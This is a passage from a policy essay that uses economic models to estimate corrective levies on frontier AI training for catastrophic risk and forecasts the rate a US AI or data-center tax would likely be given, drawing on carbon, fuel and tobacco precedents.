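| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

In some cases the best amount to spend is zero. Jones gives a rough test based on the benefit of the first dollar spent. He assumes that a life is worth about 120 years of income, that the risk is 1 percent and that half of it is removable, so people would pay 60 percent of a year's output to remove that half. He multiplies this 0.6 by 0.5, because spending a year's output would remove half of the removable risk, and by the ten years available. The result is 3, so the first dollar brings about $3 of benefit. If spending were a fifth as effective, the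 first dollar would bring 60 cents, and if the risk were 0.1 percent, it would bring 30 cents. In either case the benefit is less than the dollar spent, so it is better to spend nothing.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from ranges around the baseline. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs.

These figures are estimates of optimal spending, not tax rates. Optimal spending depends on what the money can achieve, while a corrective levy depends on the harm from one more unit of development. If no safety research worked, Jones's optimal spending would be zero, but a training run that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would still do $340 billion of expected harm. A levy would matter more in that case, because avoiding the run would be the only protection. Likewise, at a total risk of 0.1 percent, optimal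 spending in Jones's baseline is zero, but levies equal to the expected harm would total $3.4 trillion.

Safety spending and the levy affect each other. If safety spending cut the risk of each run by a third, as it cuts the total risk in Jones's baseline, the levy on each run would also fall by a third. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research, but doesn't answer.

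### How much risk to accept

Jones assumes that AI development will continue. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead ask how much risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept to have AI that can do every valuable job better than people. They assume growth is 1.75 percent a year without such AI and test rates between 5 and 40 percent with it. In the simplest case, the AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability p, or is safe forever.

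Let W₀ be total well-being without the AI and W₁ be total well-being with a safe one. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is:

p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The answer depends mostly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The table assumes a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent annual growth with AI.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
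|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behavior find them. At such values, well-being has a ceiling, and people who are already comfortable are close to it. At a value of 1.5, growth of 30 percent a year makes the future only 0.28 percent better than growth of 1.75 percent, so the planner won't risk much for the faster growth.

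EPA's carbon estimate of about $190 a ton depends on the same quantity, which EPA calls η and sets at 1.24. With that value, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 4.5 percent, sixteen times their preferred figure.

The result also depends on how far people's consumption is above the minimum needed to stay alive. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If they consumed 100 times the minimum, which seems more realistic for a rich country, the acceptable risk at a θ of 1.5 would be about 6 percent instead of 0.28 percent. A 10 percent risk is above the acceptable level in both cases, but whether a 1 percent risk is acceptable depends on which consumption figure is used.

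Growiec and Prettner also calculate that the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, even with θ at 1, which makes the planner fairly tolerant of risk. Like Jones's figures, this measures willingness to pay for safety and does not directly give the right charge for a training run.

### Where the comparison with carbon fails

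A carbon tax can charge the same amount for every ton of carbon dioxide, but the risk from AI isn't proportional to computing power. In Gan's model, each laboratory at first puts half of its computing power into capability research, which makes models stronger. With that split, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that they are not estimates. The table shows the risk when every laboratory does less capability research.

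| Share of computing power in capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 6% |

Halving the research removes only an eighth of the risk. Each percentage point cut lowers the probability by about 0.4 points as research falls from 50 to 25 percent of today's level, and by 2.4 points as it falls from 10 to 5 percent. So in this model, a levy based on the harm from the last unit of research at today's level, instead of at the best level, would be several times too low.

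A levy on the speed of AI development could even increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan separates the risk of using a powerful model, which accumulates each month, from the risk of training a stronger one. Slower development means more months of exposure at each level of capability, and it reduces total risk only because it gives safety researchers more time to learn. When Gan assumes that they learn nothing, slowing down makes catastrophe more likely.

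A developer that copies an existing model may add less risk than the one that built it first, even when both use the same computing power. But followers can also make leaders hurry. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, entirely because each races harder when it has more rivals.

A developer may also argue that a rival would build the same system anyway. If there is a 90 percent chance of that, a run that carries a risk of one in 10,000 adds only one in 100,000 to the overall risk, and the levy falls from $340 billion to $34 billion. This deduction is fair if the levy applies to only one developer, but not if it applies to all of them. Suppose two laboratories would each do the run if the other didn't. Each can truthfully say that its own decision changes nothing, so neither would owe anything,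 although together they cause the whole risk. If a levy stops both, neither can claim that the other would have done the run anyway.

No single country's levy reaches every developer. In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by a rule that binds all three. If the commercial prize for winning is smaller, rivals may respond to a small cut by speeding up.

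Much of the risk comes from competition for the prize. If each laboratory counted the whole danger to the industry but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. A levy based on the value of everyone's lives could reduce the risk further. If three laboratories are worth $1 trillion each, the loss of American lives alone would be about 1,100 times the industry's own loss, and a levy on that scale could outweigh the prize.

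Finally, no AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so the probabilities come from models, surveys and personal judgment. Estimates of the cost of carbon also differ by large factors, but they rest partly on records of how heat has affected deaths and harvests. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, Gan takes 75 percent as the top of his range and 25 percent as a cautious lower figure, Jones uses 1 percent, and some AI researchers think even that is far too high. A 20 percent deduction for taxes on work is small compared with these differences.

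### What to tax

The best tax base would be the risk itself. If outside experts could assess the risk of each training run, a developer that cut it from two in a million to one in a million would save $3.4 billion in tax. But the assessments would have to be accurate to one in a million, which nobody can achieve now, so practical proposals tax something easier to count.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data-center electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company performs as possible bases. It also discusses a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models produce and companies sell. The paper aims to make AI more efficient, and a base that suits this aim may be a poor fit for catastrophic risk.

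Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. But Faivre and Cen point out that the electricity used for AI is hard to separate from a data center's other uses, and that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. More efficient chips would also reduce the tax without making the models safer, much as a hybrid car saves fuel without relieving congestion.

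A token tax would make serving customers less profitable. This would give companies a reason to move computing power into capability research, which produces more dangerous models.

Computing power is a better base, but a levy on it would also tax work that reduces risk. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), assumes that a laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. It notes that one laboratory's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73 percent of computing costs to uses other than serving paying customers.

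The right levy depends on which of these uses the developer cuts, just as the right gasoline tax depends on how much less people drive. If serving customers carries no catastrophic risk, the levy is:

levy per unit of computing = c × H − s × R

The levy on a unit of computing should be cH − sR, where c and s are the shares of the discouraged computing that would have gone to capability research and safety research, H is the harm from a unit of capability research, and R is the harm that a unit of safety research prevents. If the developer cuts everything in proportion, c is a half and s is a twentieth, so the levy should be H/2 − R/20. If it cuts safety research first, the levy could be zero or negative.

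An exemption for safety research would fix this if tax inspectors could identify such research. Gan warns that safety research is hard to tell from capability research and can itself make models more capable, so developers could relabel their work as safety research to avoid the levy.

Competition would also undo part of the benefit. In Gan's model of the race, requiring all three laboratories to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. The risk would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which leaves none for customers.

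### When developers think the risk is smaller

A government could avoid estimating the risk by charging developers only for harm that occurs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that this works only if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

Suppose the regulator puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, while the developer puts it at one in 10 million. The developer would then count a possible $3.4 quadrillion bill as an expected cost of $340 million, a tenth of the right charge. The developer also knows that it could never pay such a bill.

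A levy charged in advance removes most of this problem, because the developer owes $3.4 billion whatever it believes. But Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the ideal charge still depends on the developer's beliefs. In their model, a developer can test a system on a limited number of users, learn about the harm it does to other people, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. Optimistic developers underestimate the harm to themselves and expect good news from testing, so they test on too many people. The regulator could correct for this if it knew how optimistic they were, but it can't rely on asking them, because developers could lower their charge by claiming to be pessimistic.

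The proof shows only that a single tax rate per user can't produce the right amount of testing when developers' beliefs are private, because optimists and pessimists respond differently to the same rate. The regulator can still get the final release right by charging nothing if it expects the system to do more good than harm, and taking all the revenue if it doesn't. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer who departed from the regulator's plan would also get the testing right, but it would really be a permit with a very large fine.

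Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage permit system. The regulator first allows full release or caps the number of users for a test. After seeing the test results, it approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. At both stages, the regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk. Britain's financial regulator has let companies test new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and several governments have approved trials of driverless cars in limited areas.

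The proposal suits fraud or misinformation better than extinction. The model assumes that a developer can reverse a release and that harm grows with the number of users. A catastrophic failure might start inside the laboratory before anyone buys the system, and nobody could undo it. A dangerous system might also behave well in a small test. The model also assumes that the regulator's beliefs are correct. If the regulator is wrong about the risk, permits will fail as well.

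### When a limit beats a tax

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared setting a price with setting a limit on quantity when companies know their costs and the government doesn't. Guerreiro and colleagues summarize his finding that a limit is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because a small mistake in the price then leads to a large mistake in the quantity.

The example from the first section shows why. Each unit costs 40 to make and causes harm of 20, and demand is P = 100 − Q, so the best output is 40. The government can impose a tax of 20 per unit or a limit of 40 units. Now suppose buyers value each unit at 10 more than the government thought. Output rises to 50 under the tax but stays at 40 under the limit.

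| Harm from each unit beyond the fortieth | Best output | Loss with the tax | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Rises by 4 with each unit | 42 | 160 | 10 |

With straight lines, the loss from the tax divided by the loss from the limit is the square of one slope over the other:

(slope of marginal harm ÷ slope of marginal value)²

In the second row of the table, this is 4², or 16.

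AI development may resemble the second row. Governments know little about what the next model is worth to its developer, so they can't predict whether a levy of $34 billion would stop the developer from building it. The danger may also rise steeply near some level of capability. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability scale, which racing laboratories cross in the last 3 of the 18 months. A limit just below the steep part would be much safer than a tax if regulators knew roughly where that part began. If they had no idea, the expected harm from each further step in capability would be more even, and a tax would look better.

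In 2009 Weitzman also argued, using climate change as his example, that when people have little evidence about extreme outcomes, they should give those outcomes a probability that shrinks only slowly as the damage grows. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Weitzman showed that the expected loss can then be infinite unless the analyst caps the possible damage, and the result depends heavily on the cap. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this holds only under special assumptions about aversion to risk and the shape of the tail.

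Expected harm is hard to estimate because most of it can come from the largest losses, which are the least understood. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, and each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely. The $1 trillion loss adds $1 billion to the expected harm, the $10 trillion loss $2 billion, the $100 trillion loss $4 billion and the $1 quadrillion loss $8 billion. The largest loss accounts for more than half of the total, and a still larger one would add even more.

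If only living Americans count, L is at most $3.4 quadrillion. If future generations count too, L has no obvious ceiling, and the levy could be almost any size. Regulators can set a limit without an exact figure, because they need to decide only whether one more step is worth its risk. They still have to judge how likely the worst outcomes are, but an error that changes the levy tenfold may not change that decision.

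### The case for a smaller levy or a subsidy

Several leading researchers reject the premise that AI poses a serious catastrophic risk. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. No measurement rules out the possibility that a training run adds only one chance in a billion of catastrophe. At that risk, the levy would be $3.4 million, which would hardly affect a $1 billion project.

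A government that is unsure which estimate to believe should average them, weighting each by its probability. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a run carries a risk of one in 10,000 and a 90 percent chance that it carries none, the average risk is one in 100,000 and the levy is $34 billion. The levy is therefore small only if the government is almost certain that the critics are right.

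One fair objection is that this reasoning would justify a huge tax on anything someone can imagine ending the world. A decade without a disaster would also do little to correct the estimate, because a small risk usually produces none. These are good reasons not to treat $34 billion as a measured harm, like the cost of a traffic jam, but weaker reasons to set the levy at zero, because, as Jones notes, the heads of several leading laboratories have themselves warned of potentially catastrophic outcomes.

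Benefits to other people are a stronger reason for a lower levy. A training run may lead to medical discoveries that help people who never pay the developer, and a corrective levy should subtract these benefits, g, as well as the developer's own share of the loss:

levy = Δp × L − b − g

About 3 million Americans die each year. Suppose treatments that prevent 1 percent of those deaths arrive one year earlier because of a run. That saves 30,000 lives, worth $300 billion at $10 million each. If the run also adds one chance in 10,000 of catastrophe, the levy falls from $340 billion to $40 billion. If the treatments instead prevent 2 percent of deaths, the government should pay the developer $260 billion.

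Jones reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper (2024) on how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Growiec and Prettner agree that longer lives would favor accepting the risk, but add that AI might also make other disasters more likely, for example by helping someone design a deadly pathogen.

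The $300 billion is probably too high for that many lives, because most people who die in a given year are old and have fewer years left to gain, and because the developer will collect part of the benefit through its prices. The argument about rivals also applies to benefits. If another company would have produced the same treatments six months later, only the lives saved in those six months count as a benefit of the run.

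Some of those treatments could also come from specialized medical models that add little catastrophic risk. A government could subsidize these directly and keep the full levy on more dangerous models.

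## Forecasting the rate an AI levy would be given

None of the main AI taxes that members of Congress proposed in 2026 would charge developers for the risk of catastrophe. Their sponsors want to fund jobs, distribute the industry's wealth, or make data centers cover the costs they impose on their neighbors. A forecast therefore has to rely on what legislatures have charged for other harms or taken from other industries.

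### The taxes on offer

The most detailed proposal is a tax on tokens, which Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced in the House in August. A large AI company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever was larger (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The token figure would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using both measures would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

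Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would pay for public jobs in fields such as housing and child care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. The Treasury could suspend the tax in a national emergency, according to PolicyRisk.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would collect shares instead of cash. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue enough new shares to give the government half of its equity. If the company was worth $1 trillion, the government would receive $500 billion. That equals the expected harm from a training run with a 1 in 6,800 chance of killing every American, but the company would owe the same shares even if its models posed no risk.

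Sanders's levy would also apply to later share issues. A company that sold new shares to pay for a training run would have to give the government an equal number for free. This would make raising money more expensive for any model, dangerous or not. The bill would affect safety mainly through shareholder votes, because a public commission would vote the government's shares and public safety would be one of its stated goals.

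Other proposals would tax data centers. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested an excise tax on their energy use to fund health care and jobs, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas put a similar tax into a bill, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies that data centers would use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen say is apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

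Senator Ron Wyden would instead tax data centers' revenue, but his draft does not specify the rate. Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested 10 percent. The table shows the proposals with the clearest terms.

| Sponsor | What the tax falls on | Rate | Purpose | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Public jobs | House bill |
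| Sanders | Shares in AI companies | 50% | Public ownership and payments to Americans | Senate bill |
| Salinas | Data-center electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public land, housing, infrastructure | House bill |
| Wyden | Data-center revenue | To be determined | Help for displaced workers | Draft |
| Moreno | State and local incentives for large AI data centers | 100% | Cancel the incentives | Senate bill |

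These rates are much lower than most of the levies calculated in the previous section. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 million kilowatt-hours, and the levy under Salinas's bill would be $2.4 million. If the run added a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the expected harm would be $3.4 billion, more than a thousand times the levy.

Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists many more options, including taxes on chips, personal data, robotaxis and layoffs. The aims he gives are to raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, protect communities near data centers, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. He doesn't mention catastrophe among them, and judging by their names, none of the 34 taxes targets it.

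Members of Congress who worry about dangerous models have mostly proposed rules rather than taxes. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Faivre and Cen discuss taxing large developers whose models carry catastrophic risks, but they suggest a tax on unusually high profits, which they acknowledge wouldn't put a price on any particular harm.

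### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Wyden will then chair the Senate committee that writes tax law.

Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage over other kinds of AI regulation, most of which need 60 votes. But the president can still veto the bill, and Trump will be in office until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers, and according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Democrats will have only 55 or 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

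An AI tax is therefore more likely to pass as part of a larger bill that Trump wants to sign. One candidate is the bill to renew federal highway spending, for which Congress must find more than $100 billion in new revenue, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Legislators won't raise the gasoline tax, so they could tax data centers to fund roads instead.

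Republican support is possible. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote the bill to tax away state incentives, and Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad". The law firms Akin and Mayer Brown both think Congress might act, but they advise the companies that would pay, so they have a commercial reason to stress that risk. Akin expects the first step to be removing tax breaks, which has more support in both parties than a new tax.

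### What governments give back

A levy's net effect on the cost of AI development is the levy minus any subsidies. Many states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, and some local governments reduce property taxes too. Virginia's exemption cost state and local governments nearly $1 billion in fiscal year 2023. Data centers in the state used about 34 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023, so the exemption was worth about 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Virginia's electricity tax would have to exceed that rate to outweigh an exemption of the same size.

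Federal tax breaks are larger, but it is less clear that they count. Ramzanali cites a calculation that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion of them in 2025, but much of what these companies do is unrelated to frontier AI. One important break, bonus depreciation, lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it instead of over several years. According to Akin, the Tax Foundation estimates that denying bonus depreciation to AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

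The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that bonus depreciation isn't a subsidy, because it removes a penalty on investment and any business can use it. The second reason is persuasive here, because the tax-to-cost ratio should leave out general tax breaks, just as it leaves out general sales taxes. It should count a sales-tax exemption that only data centers receive, though with some care, since many states also exempt factory machinery.

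If three laboratories each took in $50 billion a year, Casar's tax would collect $4.5 billion a year from them at its lowest revenue rate. Subtracting $3 billion for bonus depreciation and $0.9 billion for Virginia's exemption leaves $0.6 billion, and other states' exemptions could make the total negative. If bonus depreciation is not counted as a subsidy, $3.6 billion remains before other states' exemptions. The net rate would therefore probably be positive under this stricter definition of a subsidy, but perhaps not under the broader one.

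Where a state has a special exemption and no levy, the net rate is negative today. Moreno's tax would bring it back to zero, since the tax equals the value of the exemption. Ohio and Utah have started to limit or attach conditions to their incentives, according to Faivre and Cen. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* points out that data centers still pay a lot of tax to local governments. However, ordinary property tax isn't a charge on the risk from AI.

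### Forecasting from the harm

The obvious way to forecast a levy is to multiply the expected harm by the tax-to-cost ratios of existing taxes. The table does this for a training run that adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe (an expected harm of $3.4 billion, as calculated earlier) and one that adds a one-in-10,000 chance ($340 billion).

| Tax that supplies the ratio | Ratio | Levy if the harm is $3.4 billion | Levy if the harm is $340 billion |
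|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon permits, all US emissions | 0.01 | $34 million | $3.4 billion |
| Carbon prices, all world emissions | 0.02 | $68 million | $6.8 billion |
| Gasoline, typical US state | 0.13 | $440 million | $44 billion |
| Motor fuel, Britain | 0.62 | $2.1 billion | $210 billion |
| Cigarettes, typical US state, harm to strangers | 1.0 | $3.4 billion | $340 billion |

The forecast levies range from $34 million to $340 billion, a factor of 10,000. For a laboratory with $50 billion in annual revenue, the lowest is less than 0.1% of a year's sales and the highest is nearly seven years' sales. Agreement on the size of the risk would remove only part of this spread, because the ratios of enacted tax to estimated external cost also differ by a factor of 100.

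The table also leaves out the most common ratio, zero. Governments put no direct price on about 71 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and at least 25 countries charge no excise tax on wine. Anyone who uses ratios only from existing taxes will overestimate the likely tax on a new harm.

A deeper problem with this method is its assumption that a harm estimate 100 times larger would produce a levy 100 times larger. Canada's official estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide rose about fivefold in 2023, and the government later cut its carbon prices. If legislatures ignore a fivefold change in a fairly well-documented estimate, they are unlikely to set an AI levy in proportion to harm estimates that differ a hundredfold.

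### Forecasting from sales

It may be better to ask what share of an industry's sales legislatures have been willing to take. Some of the closest precedents are taxes on the revenue of large internet companies. Britain has taxed the revenue of search engines, social media services and online marketplaces at 2 percent since 2020. France introduced a similar tax at 3 percent in 2019. Canada enacted a 3 percent tax in 2024 but dropped it a year later, just before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

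The American nuclear waste fee is a precedent for a levy on a hazardous technology. From 1983 to 2014, nuclear plants paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour toward disposing of their waste, about 1 percent of a retail price of 10 cents. The fee covered the cost of handling waste and did not reflect the expected harm from a meltdown.

The next table applies these shares, and some from older taxes, to a laboratory with $50 billion in revenue. The gasoline row assumes a price of $4 a gallon. The last two columns compare the levy with the harm, assuming the laboratory does one large training run a year.

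| Levy | Share of sales | Amount on $50 billion | Ratio if the harm is $3.4 billion | Ratio if the harm is $340 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear waste fee | 1% | $0.5 billion | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| British digital services tax | 2% | $1 billion | 0.29 | 0.003 |
| French digital services tax | 3% | $1.5 billion | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Gasoline, typical US state | 12.5% | $6.3 billion | 1.8 | 0.02 |
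| Beer, median country | 14% | $7 billion | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Cigarettes, New York City, 2021 | 53% | $26.5 billion | 7.8 | 0.08 |

The highest amount is now 53 times the lowest, instead of 10,000 times. The first three rows, which cover fairly new or technically complex industries, differ by only a factor of three. Even a tax as heavy as New York's on cigarettes would cover only 8 percent of the harm from a run with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe.

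A new AI levy is likely to be closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Governments took generations to raise taxes on beer, tobacco and fuel to their present rates, and most customers kept buying. Congress set the first federal gasoline tax at 1 cent a gallon in 1932, when a gallon cost about 18 cents, so even that tax began at about 6 percent of the price.

Profit margins also limit the rate. If a data center keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit and can't raise its prices, a 3 percent tax on revenue takes 30 percent of the profit. Gallego's 10 percent rate would take all of it. The Cato Institute claims that even the "low single-digit rate" Wyden has in mind could push total taxes above 100 percent of profits in some places. That could happen only where margins are thin or other taxes are already high, and data centers could pass some of the cost on to customers. But companies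 will still make Cato's argument to Congress, giving legislators a reason to keep the rate low whatever the risk from AI.

The proposals fit the second method better. Casar chose 2 and 3 percent and told his interviewer that the tax would start "quite low". When Wyden published his plan in August, he had settled on a tax on revenue but was still asking the public how the government should spend the money.

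A first federal levy on AI or data centers would probably take between 1 and 5 percent of the taxed sales, most likely 2 or 3 percent. There is perhaps a one in six chance that Congress enacts one before Trump leaves office, rising to about one in two by the end of 2032. The chance that it bases the rate on an estimate of catastrophic risk is probably no more than 1 in 50. These probabilities are judgments based on a few precedents, and someone who gave more weight to the election results could reasonably double the one-in-six estimate.

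### When the sales method would fail

Mass unemployment could make 3 percent far too low. Ramzanali notes that about three quarters of federal revenue, roughly $4 trillion a year, comes from taxes on labor. If AI destroyed enough jobs to cut that by a tenth, the government would need another $400 billion. AI companies would have to sell more than $13 trillion of services for a 3 percent tax to raise that much. Congress would have to raise the rate a great deal or tax something else, such as profits and capital gains.

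A disaster could also break the pattern. If an AI system killed thousands of people, voters might demand a much higher charge, though governments would probably impose bans and licenses first. A tax of 50 percent of sales would then matter less than a rule that stopped the most dangerous training runs.

The method could also fail, less obviously, if Congress chose a tax base that had little to do with sales. Salinas's tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would take a shrinking share of revenue as chips became more efficient. Sanders's levy would take half the value of a company that might have no profits. The percentages in the table are little help in forecasting the rate of either.

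The forecast also depends on the choice of precedents. If internet companies are the right comparison, the rate would be 2 or 3 percent. If AI becomes as unpopular as tobacco and its customers prove as loyal, the long-run rate could be 50 percent.

### How AI differs from carbon

An AI levy should be easier to collect than a carbon tax on households. Only a few companies train the largest models, and most voters would never see the charge on a bill. In Canada, the carbon price on industry outlasted the charge on households, but industrial companies bargained it down. This suggests that having few payers makes a levy easier to keep in place but harder to set at a high rate.

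Faivre and Cen raise the same concern. AI companies have money and technical knowledge, while the workers and communities a tax is supposed to help are scattered. The companies can ask for exemptions, credits and narrow definitions that lower the effective rate without changing the headline rate. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates.

For now, public opinion is more favorable than it was for carbon taxes. Voters chose to restrict data centers in 52 of the 53 local measures decided by mid-November, according to Akin. Exit polls found that 76 percent of voters opposed a new data center in their community and 56 percent called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*.

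Much of this opposition seems to concern electricity bills, water and jobs, so it helps a tax on data centers more than a tax on dangerous training runs, which most people will never see. If Congress removes tax breaks and makes data centers pay for their own power, voters may lose interest even though the risk of catastrophe hasn't changed.

Some technology leaders say they are willing to pay more tax. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that extreme inequality would justify heavier taxes, and warned billionaires that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob", according to Roll Call. The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo has said his firm would pay a 10 percent tax on the AI tokens it uses. Sanders's bill also quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in support of a public wealth fund. Oil companies rarely offered this much, but these are mainly offers to share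 the gains from AI, and supporting a wealth fund doesn't commit a company to paying $3.4 billion for each training run.

But rivalry with China pushes the rate down. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down in America and move it elsewhere. Countries have long had a similar worry that a carbon tax would drive factories abroad, but few people thought losing steel mills would give another country a decisive military advantage, as some people expect losing the lead in AI would. Fear of losing the industry will therefore probably lower the rate of an AI levy more than it lowered carbon tax rates.

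The dispute about risk matters less than it may appear, because doubts about the harm from carbon were never large enough to explain its low price. But it gives opponents of a levy a simple argument, because legislators who want to tax catastrophic risk have to cite a model or a survey, whereas those who want to tax cigarettes can cite deaths from smoking.

These differences make some kind of AI levy more likely than a national carbon tax was, but they give much less reason to expect a high rate. Public anger and the need for revenue may get a levy through Congress, while the companies, the fear of China and the threat of a veto hold the rate down.

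### Is a small levy worth having?

A small levy could pay for a great deal of oversight. Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2026, according to Faivre and Cen. A 3 percent tax on one laboratory with $50 billion in revenue would raise $1.5 billion, 150 times as much. A tax of 0.1 percent would raise $50 million. The United States already pays for tobacco regulation through fees on tobacco companies.

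A levy would fund safety inspectors only if the law directed the revenue to them. Casar would spend it on jobs, Wyden on displaced workers and Salinas partly on public land. These may be good uses, but they would not make training runs safer.

A small levy on revenue would do little to discourage dangerous runs, even if it raised as much as a corrective one. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $5 billion in revenue. A 3 percent tax would cost it $150 million whether the training run carries no risk or a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. A small tax can remove a useful share of the avoidable loss only if it falls on the harmful activity, which a tax on sales mostly does not.

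Supporters can reply that governments may raise the rate later, once they have built the system for collecting it. Congress did raise the cigarette tax by 62 cents in 2009, but it hasn't raised the gasoline tax since 1993, and carbon prices tend to stay near their opening level. A levy set as a percentage of revenue would at least keep up with inflation. Casar's rate would rise with unemployment, without another vote. A levy for catastrophic risk could work the same way only if someone found a measure of danger that rises well before a disaster.

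Economists could also learn from a small levy. They don't know how much customers would cut their use of AI if it cost 3 percent more, whether laboratories would respond by doing more training, or how much computing would move abroad. They also need a workable definition of what is being taxed. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the policy group American Action Forum, asked how anyone would identify a single token. To run the tax, officials would have to choose a definition and collect records, though rapid changes in the price of AI could hide the effect of a 3 percent charge.

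The strongest argument against a small levy is that companies may treat payment as permission. Faivre and Cen call this a "moral license". The best-known evidence is an experiment, published in 2000 by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which several Israeli day-care centers began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine, apparently because parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

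AI laboratories may feel little guilt that a tax could relieve. The greater danger is that legislators will think they have dealt with the problem, or that companies will accept a 3 percent tax in exchange for weaker safety rules. A government that relied on AI tax revenue to build highways would also lose money whenever it stopped a dangerous project. Sanders's plan would increase this conflict of interest, because a public fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

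Governments have collected large sums from smokers and still banned smoking in offices and restaurants, which suggests that revenue from an activity doesn't always stop governments from restricting it. A small AI levy is therefore probably worth having if Congress spends part of it on oversight and passes it alongside safety rules. It would not be worth having if Congress gave up those rules to get it.

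### What would prove the forecast wrong

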